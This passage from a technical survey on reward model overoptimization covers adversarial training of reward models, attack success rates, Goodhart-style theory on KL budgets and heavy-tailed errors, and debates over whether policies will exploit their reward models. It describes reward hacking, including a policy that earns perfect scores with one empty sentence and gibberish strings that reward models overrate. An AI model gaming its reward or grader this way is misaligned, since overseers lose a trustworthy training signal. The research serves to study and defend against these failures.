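Like an ensemble, the method misses errors that its reward models share. All the retrained models had 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger reward model would need fewer attacked examples.

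Tamber and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter policies against reward models that combined four kinds of adversarial training. A language model compared these policies with ones trained against an ordinary reward model, and rated them better in about 46% of comparisons and worse in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The difference is small but statistically significant. The policies trained against the adversarially trained reward models also moved less far from where they started.

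One of these reward models had a higher validation loss than the ordinary one and still trained a better policy. This is further evidence against the broad form of the equal-loss hypothesis.

Retraining may not always be necessary. *HARVE* (2026) describes a method that edits only the weights that turn a reward model's hidden state into a score. From a small set of good and exploitative answers, it identifies directions in the hidden states associated with exploitation and removes the part of the weights that responds to them. Across eight reward models, this improved robustness to exploitative answers more than fine-tuning did, without harming general performance. The method needed several directions at once, which suggests that exploitation involves more than a single surface feature such as length.

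### Does robustness carry over to other attacks?

A reward model's resistance to one attack is useful only if the policy's own search resembles that attack. To test whether such resistance extends to other attacks, Tamber and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models against one kind of input at a time, then attacked them in several ways. The table gives attack success rates for medium-strength training.

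| Training | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Four methods combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

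Training a reward model against one attack gives it some protection against others, but much less than against the attack it trained on. Training on gradient-guided swaps cut the success of those swaps by 27 points and the success of plausible word swaps by only about 2. Even after training with the combined method, which added small perturbations of the model's internal word representations to the three kinds of edited text, plausible word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time, but their average number of steps rose from 49 to 83. When an attack is allowed this many steps, the number it takes is more informative than its success rate.

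Training on paraphrases did little against any of the attacks, although it had improved accuracy on reWordBench's altered questions. A reward model's average error under distribution shift therefore does not reliably indicate how well it resists adversarial search, as was also true of image classifiers.

Training a reward model on failures found by deliberate search can also help it handle other kinds of shift. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used a reward model's own scores to generate answers that it would misjudge, then added these to its training data, enlarging it by about 10%. They tested the retrained models on answers altered in four ways that the training hadn't specifically targeted: padding, capitalization, repetition and misspelling. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones, though they did slightly worse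 with capitalization. Accuracy on unaltered comparisons fell by half a point to two points. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that the method gives general robustness, since no one can generate every possible failure.

Two other projects are more encouraging. In Kirchner and colleagues' maths experiments, the verifiers also became more robust to attacks that differed from the ones in training. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a separate network, the auditor, to recognize exploitation from a reward model's internal representations. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. A policy that learned to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy. Exploits in different domains may therefore share some signs in the reward model's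 representations, even when their wording has little in common.

The most worrying counterexample is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model that Tiwari and colleagues tested alongside the other two. Their token search failed completely against it, and its average score for flawed solutions fell from 0.66 to 0.44. But when they trained a policy against it with ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy reached a perfect score within 100 steps while solving none of the problems. It had learned to write one sentence with no mathematical content. The policy was small and the problems were hard, so low accuracy would be expected with any reward model, but this one clearly failed by giving a perfect score to an empty solution.

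This reward model learned to find the first wrong step in a solution, and a solution that makes no claims has none. A larger model trained for the same purpose could well make the same mistake, because the mistake comes at least partly from what developers trained the model to measure. Tiwari and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning against the 7-billion-parameter model that had partly resisted their token search, so it is unknown whether its apparent advantage over the smaller model would have lasted.

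## What theory predicts about size, data and search

Several theoretical results bear on whether scale will end overoptimization. Experiments test reward models only up to some size and some strength of search, whereas proofs can cover any size and any search. But the proofs rely on assumptions that real reward models may not meet.

### When a reward model's errors are only noise

Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus an error Z that is independent of X. Gao and colleagues prove that if both are normally distributed, an answer with proxy reward s has an expected gold reward of

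E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))

The proof uses the standard fact that when two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of the first rises with the second at a rate equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the second. Since Z is independent of X, the covariance of X with X + Z is Var(X), and the variance of X + Z is Var(X) + Var(Z). The formula also holds approximately when X is normal and Z is small and bounded.

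If the gold reward has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25, each extra point of proxy reward brings 1/1.25, or 0.8, points of gold reward on average. The other 0.2 points are error. By the accuracy formula that Wen and colleagues derived, this proxy would rank about 85% of pairs correctly. A larger reward model that cut the error variance to 0.1 would raise this rate from 0.8 to 0.91.

With errors like these, the rate is positive at every proxy reward, so more search always raises the gold reward, and a larger reward model only makes optimization more efficient. In experiments, however, the gold reward peaks. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must violate these assumptions or that other kinds of Goodhart's law must apply.

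They interpret the coefficients of their fitted laws in the same terms. The proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to √KL, so they take the difference between its slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, so they regard the smaller β of larger reward models as a gain in robustness. Neither coefficient captures adversarial Goodhart.

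This interpretation works better for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning law, d(α − β log d), the value of α depends on the unit of KL divergence. Converting from nats to bits mixes some of β into α, so α can't measure noise alone. β is also hard to interpret, because any error that grows as the search gets stronger would bend the curve downward. A smaller β could mean that the reward model handles unfamiliar answers better in general, or only the ones this search reached.

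### Heavy tails and errors that depend on quality

Independent errors can still be disastrous if extreme ones are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed rewards, for which the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They construct a policy that behaves almost exactly like the starting policy but scores above some very high threshold t with probability c/t. This raises the average reward by roughly c or more, and the cost is

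KL ≈ (c/t) · log((c/t) / P(reward > t))

where P is the probability under the starting policy. Suppose P(reward > t) is 1/t³. With c = 10 and a threshold of one million, the policy gains about 10 points for 0.0003 nats. If P(reward > t) is instead e^(−t), which is a light tail, the same gain costs about 10 nats at any high threshold.

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can therefore reach any proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to where it started. If the true worth of answers is light-tailed, the gold reward then stays near its starting value because the policy has barely moved. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A KL penalty does not prevent it, although their proof shows only that such policies exist, not that training would find them.

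For light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, by contrast, they prove that the best policy's expected gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. The encouraging result for normal noise therefore extends to a much wider class of errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

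To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were approximately normal. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify, but overall the evidence pointed to light tails. Comparing two models from different families can't establish whether tails change with size.

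If the errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why gold rewards peak. Kwa and colleagues' main explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality. In one of their examples, true quality is normally distributed with variance 1. The reward model makes errors with variance 4 on answers within one standard deviation of average and scores all others perfectly. Although its average error is zero at every level of quality, answers that score at least 1 have an average quality of about 0.74, while those that score at least 3 average only about 0.34. Most of the highest scores go to middling answers with large errors, because these are much more common than excellent answers.

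Dependence alone is not enough to cause a peak. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, let the gold reward and the error be jointly normal with covariance c. At high proxy rewards, the gold reward then rises at the rate

(Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c)

If the gold reward has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25, a covariance of 0.2 gives a rate of 0.73 and a covariance of −0.2 gives 0.94. The rate stays positive whenever the gold reward varies more than the error. In a second example, Majka and El-Mhamdi make large, heavy-tailed errors most likely on the worst answers, and optimization then drives the gold reward to its minimum. It falls faster when the tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail is no longer a reliable guide once errors depend on quality.

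The gold reward can rise and then fall only if error relates to quality differently at high proxy scores than at ordinary ones. A larger reward model can postpone the peak by correcting errors on the highest-scoring answers. Lowering average error helps less if most of the corrections are on other answers.

### How rare a failure optimization can reach

The strength of the search determines which errors matter. Let A be a set of bad answers that the starting policy π₀ produces with probability p and the optimized policy π with probability q. If we record only whether an answer is in A, we discard information, and discarding information cannot increase the KL divergence. This is the data processing inequality, and it gives

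KL(π ‖ π₀) ≥ q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training language models with best-of-n samples, uses this bound to calculate how far a policy must move to reach a given success rate. If the event is certain (q = 1), the second term is zero and the policy must move at least log(1/p) nats.

Ten nats can therefore make an event certain when its initial probability was about 1 in 22,000. A specific string of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, has an initial probability of 1 in 10^400, and making it certain takes 100 · log 10,000, or about 921 nats. The table compares the number of nats needed with the chance that best-of-n draws such an answer at least once.

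| Starting probability of the bad answer | Nats to make it certain | Chance with best-of-16 | Chance with best-of-1,000 | Chance with best-of-60,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 27.6 | negligible | negligible | 0.000006% |
| 1 in 10^400 | 921 | negligible | negligible | negligible |

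Suppose a reward model scores every ordinary answer sensibly but gives its highest score to a 100-token string that the policy almost never produces. Best-of-60,000 sampling will almost certainly miss the string, so the reward model looks robust. An attacker who edits tokens using gradients doesn't sample from the policy, so the string's low probability is no obstacle. Such searches have found gibberish with very high scores using modest computation. A reward model can therefore be robust to mild optimization but fragile under a strong search.

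The bound also relates average error to the amount of search a reward model can withstand. If a larger reward model makes bad, high-scoring answers a thousand times rarer, the policy needs 6.9 (log 1,000) more nats to reach them reliably. Robustness to search then grows only with the logarithm of the reduction in the failure rate. Reward models would steadily become more robust to best-of-n, but barely more robust to an attacker who ignores the policy's probabilities.

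*Mining or Synthesis?* illustrates how drawing more samples exposes rare errors. The researchers replaced 20% of the correct answers in a set of maths problems with "0", then measured how often Llama-3.1-8B produced a solution that matched one of these false answers. The rate was 4.3% with two samples per problem and 28.1% with sixteen. If every sample had the same chance of a match, the 4.3% rate would imply about 30% with sixteen samples, so repetition explains most of the increase. Training on the sets of sixteen still gave better accuracy after four rounds (19.1% against 12.7%), because they also contained more correct solutions.

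The limit on rarity applies to an answer the policy gives every time. Giving a very rare answer occasionally takes much less KL divergence. Using the 921-nat string in 1% of answers takes only about 9.2 nats. Kwa and colleagues searched for a string that the 7-billion-parameter reward model would score highly, and found one to which the Llama model assigned a log-probability of about −1,340 nats. They calculated that using it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The policy would gain far more reward if it used the same KL divergence to give ordinary high-scoring answers more often.

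An optimizer with a KL penalty of strength β would adopt the 921-nat string only if it scored about 921β higher than ordinary answers. The strongest gibberish attack scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers, which would be enough to justify such a string only if β were below about 0.03. Without a penalty, the objective does not rule the string out, and the only protection is that training may never find it.

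KL divergence is an even weaker safeguard for systems that act over long periods. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves that a policy can imitate its starting policy until something unprecedented happens and only then begin to optimize. Most of the KL divergence it is allowed is still unused at that point, so a small total divergence does not guarantee that every action is ordinary.

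*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* proves a bound that is useful only for very mild optimization. If all of the proxy's errors lie in an interval of width M, optimization changes the average gap between proxy and gold reward by at most M√(KL/2). Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, so the gap changes by at most 0.31M. Best-of-n reaches 2 nats at about n = 20, and from there on the bound is no better than the obvious limit of M.

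Stronger guarantees depend on how the reward model's error is measured. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that n must be large enough to find good answers but not so large that best-of-n selects answers the reward model wrongly scores highly. Even with the best n, the guaranteed loss shrinks only with the cube root of the mean-squared error, so a thousandfold reduction in that error cuts the guaranteed loss tenfold. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that mean-squared error is the wrong measure, because doubling every score changes it without changing which answers best-of-n selects. When error is measured by how well the reward model ranks pairs of answers, best-of-n is optimal, meaning that no other method does better with the same imperfect reward model. The paper still proposes a modified version to reduce overoptimization.

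### How many parameters a smooth function needs

An attacker succeeds when a small change to the input produces a large change in the output. A network's Lipschitz constant L limits this, since it is the largest ratio of the change in output to the change in input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound on L for networks that fit their training data closely. With n training points in D dimensions and P parameters, the bound is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

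L ≥ √(nD/P)

A network with only about n parameters can fit the data, but its output must change steeply somewhere. Keeping the maximum steepness, L, constant as the problem grows takes about nD parameters. Below that number, halving the lower bound on L takes four times as many parameters.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The network's output varies smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
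- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Normal distributions in many dimensions have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels are noisy, and the network fits them more closely than the noise should allow.

The proof starts with the probability that one fixed function fits labels chosen at random from +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, if the function has Lipschitz constant L, either the region where it equals +1 or the region where it equals −1 must have a probability below roughly e^(−D/L²). The chance that the function fits all n points is then at most about e^(−nD/L²). A network with P parameters can represent about e^P meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For any of them to have a fair chance of fitting the data, P must be at least about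 nD/L², which rearranges to the bound.

A smooth fit requires about nD parameters, but having that many doesn't guarantee one. Bubeck and Sellke show that a smooth function of about that size exists, but ordinary training may find a steep one instead. This fits Howe and colleagues' finding that adversarial training consistently protected language models while size alone did not. Even a smooth fit to the training data doesn't ensure correct answers on new inputs, and Bubeck and Sellke describe the connection between smoothness and generalization as an open problem.

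They also made a rough estimate for ImageNet, which they called highly speculative. The full dataset has about 14 million images, each with around 200,000 numbers. They guessed that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than 200,000, which implies that a robust classifier needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust classifiers of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. If the estimate is right, image classifiers have poor robustness partly because they are too small, and a much larger network could do better with suitable training.

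For reward models the estimate is even less certain, because nobody knows the effective dimension of a written answer. If it were 1,000, the 90,000 comparisons in Gao and colleagues' experiments would require about 90 million parameters, which is within the range of proxy sizes they tested. The 26 million comparisons behind Skywork-Reward-V2 would require 26 billion, more than three times the size of its 8-billion-parameter version. More preference data would then require a larger reward model.

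However, this applies only to a reward model that fits the noise in its labels. Many reward models see each comparison once during training, which leaves them little chance to memorize labelers' mistakes. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early can avoid the need for a large network. Training a small network to imitate a large one does not avoid that need, unless the large one is exponentially larger. A developer who compresses a robust reward model to save compute may therefore lose some of its robustness.

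### How much gain the preference data can support

The isoperimetry theorem concerns a shortage of parameters, but a reward model can also be short of information. Aouad and colleagues ask how much gold reward any policy could gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. Their model treats the gold rewards of all possible answers as independent normal draws with variance σ². Each answer suits a given prompt with probability a, and whoever collects the comparisons chooses them without knowing the rewards or the future prompt. They prove that

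gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2aM)})

The proof handles the two limits separately. For the KL limit, let R be the reward of the chosen answer and μ its average under the starting policy. A general inequality bounds the expected value of any quantity f under a new policy by the KL divergence plus log E₀[e^f], where E₀ is the average under the starting policy. Taking f = t(R − μ) for a positive number t gives

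gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the data limit, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which at most 2aM on average suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so choosing an answer outside them brings no expected gain. The policy's best option is therefore to pick the best answer that appears in the comparisons. The best of m independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) in expectation, and allowing for the random number of suitable answers gives a bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2aM)).

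Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals their complete ranking. The policy then chooses the best answer from a random subset of suitable size. When K and M are large, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. Noisy labels leave the form of the law unchanged but require more comparisons.

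The useful KL budget therefore grows like log(aM), so ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats. With 300,000 comparisons and a = 0.01, the data limit is 8.7 nats, which gives a gain of 4.2σ. With 3 million comparisons, the limit is 11 nats and the gain is 4.7σ. Stopping below the limit gives up some of the possible gain, and going past it risks overoptimization.

Their experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model tested the part of the law that concerns data. They used best-of-n and a second method that reweights sampled answers to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty. Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, a straight line in √(log M) fitted with an R² between 0.947 and 0.992. The law fitted well even though the gold scores weren't normally distributed; on the four prompts the researchers examined, the scores were skewed towards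 low values.

This is good evidence for slow growth but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because each fit has two free constants and only ten trained reward models, and log M fits nearly as well. The search also stopped at 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats, so a reward model whose gold reward would have peaked later looks worse than it is.

The theory doesn't explain overoptimization itself. Its ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected reward given the comparisons, so an answer that appears in no comparison gets an average score. As optimization against this proxy increases, the expected gold reward stops rising but never falls. A real reward model has to extrapolate to unfamiliar answers, and the gold reward can fall when it scores some of them much too high.

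Reward model size doesn't appear in the law either. In the theory, knowing how good one answer is doesn't help predict how good another is, whereas real reward models generalize, and larger ones probably generalize better. One can include this benefit through a, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts. Only the product aM matters, so a larger reward model that makes each comparison relevant to ten times as many prompts has the same effect as ten times the data.

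But a can't exceed 1, which, taken literally, puts a ceiling on what size can achieve with fixed data. With the 90,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues used, the data limit at a = 1 is 12.1 nats and a gain of 4.9σ, however large the reward model. The improvement they saw with size would then have to level off beyond the sizes they tested. The actual ceiling could be higher, because pretraining gives a model a good deal of information about which answers people like before it is trained on any comparisons.

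If data are the limit, the choice of comparisons matters more than their number. The law assumes that developers collect all their comparisons in advance, without looking for the reward model's mistakes. Adversarial training breaks that assumption, and Bukharin and colleagues needed only about 1,000 adversarial pairs per round to make a large difference.

Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers breaks it too. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law to estimate the benefit. If developers divide a run of total distance d = √KL into k equal stages and retrain the reward model before each one, the gold reward becomes

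R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak then comes at k times the distance and is k times as high, so two stages would double both. Retraining reduces only the loss from the β term and does not change regressional Goodhart. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. It must also fail once the stages become very short, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

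## Arguments over whether reward models need adversarial robustness

Regular retraining would matter less if larger reward models were hard to exploit. AI researchers have publicly disagreed about whether to expect this of larger models, and about whether training a policy requires a reward model that is hard to exploit. Two of these disputes, from 2022 and 2023, included claims specific enough to check against later results.

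### More data, larger models and adversarial inputs

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that most of AI's power will come from systems that do short tasks with gradable results, such as planning a cheap bridge that carries a given load. They concede in a footnote that a system trained on such grades may overoptimize them, but say that regularization (restraints on training, such as a KL penalty) can probably fix this.

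In the comments below the essay, a skeptic about scale cited InstructGPT, where optimizing against a model of human scores first raised the real scores and then lowered them. An advocate of scale replied that GPT-2's adversarial examples and overfitting had been much worse than GPT-3's.

The skeptic's main evidence was a set of plots comparing classifiers' ordinary accuracy with their accuracy on shifted or adversarial images. On naturally shifted photographs, models trained on more data were above the trend line. Two versions of CLIP with ordinary accuracies of about 60% and 63% reached about 53% and 55% on these photographs. On adversarial images, most models trained on more data were below the trend line, and adversarially trained models did far better. The skeptic assumed that a larger model and more data have similar effects, and concluded that scale alone would not remove adversarial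 failures.

This argument is now weaker for natural shift. Much of CLIP's advantage came from the variety of its images, and the advantage of CLIP-style models mostly disappears once the comparison accounts for training data. Model size and the amount of data are still alike in that both move classifiers along the line without raising them above it.

The half about adversarial images has held up better. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), from the research organization FAR.AI, reports early results on language models. Models fine-tuned only on ordinary data gained little robustness from size, while adversarially trained models clearly became more robust with size. The skeptic's plots couldn't have shown the second result, because they compared adversarial training with extra data and did not include adversarial training at a much larger scale.

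The advocate had four replies:

- The attacked systems were tiny. KataGo, a superhuman Go program that researchers had beaten with an adversarial opponent, had perhaps 10 million parameters.
- There was little research on how adversarial robustness scales, and what existed suggested that it increases.
- According to isoperimetry theory, much larger networks would be sufficient for robustness, and might be necessary.
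- A huge literature on defenses had produced almost nothing that lasted more than a year or two, which suggests that small networks may be impossible to defend.

Bukharin and colleagues' attack usually worked against a reward model with 340 billion parameters, so small size no longer explains why attacks succeed. Ordinary defenses haven't made KataGo robust either. Researchers tried three natural ones, including adding positions from the known attack to its training data, and new adversaries trained with fairly little compute reliably beat all three. These experiments didn't test a Go network a thousand times larger, so the advocate's guess about Go is still open.

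The second reply was fair in 2022. One of the few earlier results was a fitted curve for image classifiers. Larger models did better, but they had been adversarially trained, with a 30-step attack in training and a 20-step attack in testing. Later work also found that adversarial training works better on larger networks, but that extra compute brings poor returns on small images.

The third reply reverses the theorem. Bubeck and Sellke prove that a smooth fit requires many parameters, not that having many parameters is enough for training to find one. On the fourth reply, the skeptic correctly pointed out that the failure of defenses on small models is no evidence that large models will be robust without defenses. The theorem does make it plausible, though, that some of those defenses could not have worked on models that small.

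On image classifiers, the skeptic was mostly right about size alone. But the dispute started with InstructGPT, where the advocate has a better case. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models suffer less from overoptimization even without adversarial training. The skeptic treated overoptimization as an adversarial problem, but the classifier plots can't establish that it is one.

Even people who worry about robustness take the advocate's position seriously. In a later talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI notes that some 10,000 papers on adversarial examples have not solved the problem, but also that other problems remained unsolved after more than a decade of research until more compute and data solved them. Gleave is concerned with timing, specifically whether the first models able to do serious large-scale harm will still be vulnerable to simple attacks.

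### The policy as an attacker

Gleave and McLean (2023) make the general case for worrying in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. They divide an AI project into a main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems, which people use to train or check it. A reward model is a helper. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A moderately well-resourced adversary can exploit any current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task.
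2. When a helper supplies the training signal, exploiting the helper is part of what training rewards the main system for.
3. The main system will therefore exploit the helper, and the attempt to align it will fail.

The second step separates reward models from many other helpers. Gleave and McLean give subjective ratings to five approaches:

| Approach | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
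| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work too hard for them alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, followed by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only audit the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

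Imitation learning gives the main system little to exploit because the system only has to match a fixed set of examples. It can overfit to them, which is fairly harmless, but imitation also limits it to about human performance. An auditing tool provides no training signal, so the main system isn't directly trained to exploit it. Developers still introduce some pressure to do so if they use the tool's results to decide when to stop a run or change its settings.

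For the first step, Gleave and McLean rely heavily on Go. An adversary trained with less than 14% of KataGo's compute beat a superhuman version of it 97% of the time, and the exploit also worked against two other Go programs. It still worked when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level. They chose Go because they expected its programs to be hard to exploit, since programs that play to win already train against an opponent.

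They also cite image classification, where the DensePure defense guaranteed 77.8% accuracy against very small changes to ImageNet photographs. With changes three times as large, still invisible to people, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 54.6%, below the 62% that AlexNet, an early neural network, reached on unaltered photographs in 2012.

This is good evidence that attackers can find failures in capable systems, but weaker evidence about what a policy will find, because the attackers were built for the purpose. Gleave and McLean acknowledge that the adversary may in practice be "a relatively stupid optimization process". An attack also depends on what the attacker knows, from a rough idea of the helper's design to full access to its weights. A policy in ordinary reinforcement learning is somewhere in between, since it receives scores for its answers but not the reward model's gradients.

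The second step is mathematically correct, since optimization favors every answer that the reward model overrates. But it also favors good answers that the model scores correctly, and in practice these are often easier to find. A policy is an attacker in Gleave and McLean's sense, but so far it has usually been a weak one. In Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic test, ordinary overoptimization found far fewer failures than a policy trained to look for them.

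### Being right only near the current policy

A commenter on the second essay objected to the third step, arguing that developers can let the policy improve for a while, ask people to compare its latest answers, update the reward model and repeat, instead of optimizing against a fixed reward model. Any exploit the policy has found will appear among those answers, and people will mark it down. At any moment the reward model may fail badly on inputs found by deliberate search, but it only needs to be right, on average, about answers like the current policy's. The KL penalty helps by keeping the policy from moving too far between updates.

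On this view, poor adversarial robustness is just poor sample efficiency. The reward model needs more human comparisons, and the method gets worse gradually. The commenter added that larger models need less feedback, that developers have strong commercial reasons to reduce the amount further, and that the method still requires people to be hard to fool.

Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary training from human feedback. If the policy is the final product, the reward model doesn't need to be robust as long as the feedback produces a good policy. Gleave expected that, at worst, the policy would move from one exploit to the next, making it useless but probably not dangerous.

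Later results support the commenter on the central point. Two rounds of adversarial training were enough to stop Bukharin and colleagues' attack. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, reward models trained on several kinds of attack still failed against plausible word swaps, but that matters less here because the policy wasn't making those edits. The data on size also mildly support the commenter, since larger reward models generally improved faster as Gao and colleagues added comparisons.

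The KL limit is a less certain protection. In the same experiments, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy acted like stopping early, so any safety it provided came from doing less optimization. But the commenter's argument needs a limit on how far the policy moves between updates to the reward model. PPO already has something similar, since its objective implicitly penalizes distance from a recent version of the policy. Gao and colleagues report that this made the KL divergence grow much more slowly and appeared to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, though they don't know why. Small steps may keep the policy from jumping to a distant exploit before it has tried better answers nearby, but nobody has tested this with a reward model that is updated during training.

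The commenter also expected DPO, then new, to resolve the robustness concern completely because it needs no separate reward model. Gleave guessed that reward hacking would become implicit instead of disappearing, since DPO starts from the same objective, and suggested studying DPO the way Gao and colleagues had studied reward models. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues did so a year later and found that win rates rose and then fell with DPO too, so the commenter's prediction failed.

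The commercial success of training from human feedback also doesn't quite show that reward models can do without adversarial robustness. In slides for a lecture course, Lambert calls overoptimization common in practice and describes reward model accuracy as a proxy for a proxy, since the model is learned from data that capture people's preferences incompletely. Developers may stop optimizing before the damage becomes serious, and they lose little by stopping if they don't need the policy to improve much more.

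### What fresh feedback costs

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many comparisons it takes to correct exploits. Gleave argued that the gap in sample efficiency could be the difference between linear and exponential growth. If people have to correct most exploits one by one, the number of comparisons could grow so large that a developer might as well drop the reward model and train on human judgments directly. The number stays manageable if each correction generalizes to many similar exploits.

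Two formulas put rough numbers on this. The first is the estimate by Gao and colleagues for a run of total distance d with a new reward model in each of k equal stages. Each stage adds

(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k))

so k of them bring βd log k more gold reward than a single stage of length d would. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, about 0.69βd, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. The gain is also proportional to β, which is smaller for larger reward models, so size and retraining partly substitute for each other. At d = 9, for example, halving β raises the gold reward as much as splitting the run into three stages does.

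If a developer keeps the length of each stage fixed, the total distance and the number of comparisons both grow in proportion to the number of stages, which is the linear case. Aouad and colleagues' limit for comparisons collected in advance is close to Gleave's exponential case, because the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the distance from 3 to 6 raises the divergence from 9 to 36 nats, which would take about 500 billion times as many comparisons if they were collected in advance, but twice as many with retraining.

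The contrast is unreliable because the two results use different optimization methods, whose nats aren't comparable, and because the linear case depends on assumptions that nobody has tested. Gao and colleagues assume that α and β are the same in every stage, so each new reward model must be as good on the latest answers as the first was on the original ones, even though later answers may be harder to judge. They also assume that the distances, which are square roots of KL divergence, add up across stages, because KL divergence in their runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the policy unlearns in one stage the exploit it found in the previous one, as in Gleave's worst case, the total distance doesn't measure progress.

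Even linear growth can require a lot of labor when each comparison takes long to judge. If a person needed five minutes for each of the 90,000 comparisons behind a reward model in the original experiments, the work would take about 7,500 hours, or roughly four working years. If the answers were large programs or research reports that take a day to compare, each stage would take about 360 working years. Even a thousand well-chosen comparisons would take four working years. The commenter's argument is therefore much stronger for chatbot replies than for long tasks.

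Gleave also expected the amount of training to grow. A little human feedback is enough when it only has to bring out abilities that a model already has from pretraining. To go well beyond the best people whose work is in the training data, a model would need far more reinforcement learning, and people couldn't supply feedback fast enough to keep up with the exploits. Another commenter doubted this, because a network that models many people accurately may already need to be more capable than any of them. Bringing out its existing abilities could then be enough to reach superhuman performance.

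Work that people can't judge at all is a harder problem, because fresh feedback corrects an exploit only if someone recognizes it. Scalable oversight gives people AI assistance with such work, but the assistants could be exploited in the same way. Gleave suggested that the overseer say "I don't know" on suspicious inputs and pass them on for closer study. The overseer would then need only to detect attacks, not judge them correctly. That is probably easier, though detection is also unsolved.

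Gleave also proposed a stricter version of retraining for cases where people can judge the work:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model for one stage.
2. Collect human comparisons of its answers and update the reward model.
3. Return the policy to where it was before the stage and repeat the stage with the new reward model.
4. Move on only when people approve of the result.

The policy developers keep would then never have been rewarded for an exploit that people could recognize. This method would need more feedback than the usual one, and Gleave suggested using the amount of extra feedback to measure how much the lack of robustness matters. The same experiment could help test the effect of size. If larger reward models needed fewer repetitions per stage, that would be direct evidence that scale reduces the amount of feedback needed.

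The two also disagreed about whether temporary exploits do lasting harm. The commenter thought such failures would be benign, appear early and mostly reduce the quality of the product. Gleave's main concern was that rewarding bad behavior, even briefly, might strengthen some part of the policy that works against its developers. Later penalties could remove that part or train it to hide better. Neither had much evidence at the time.

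### Policies that model their grader

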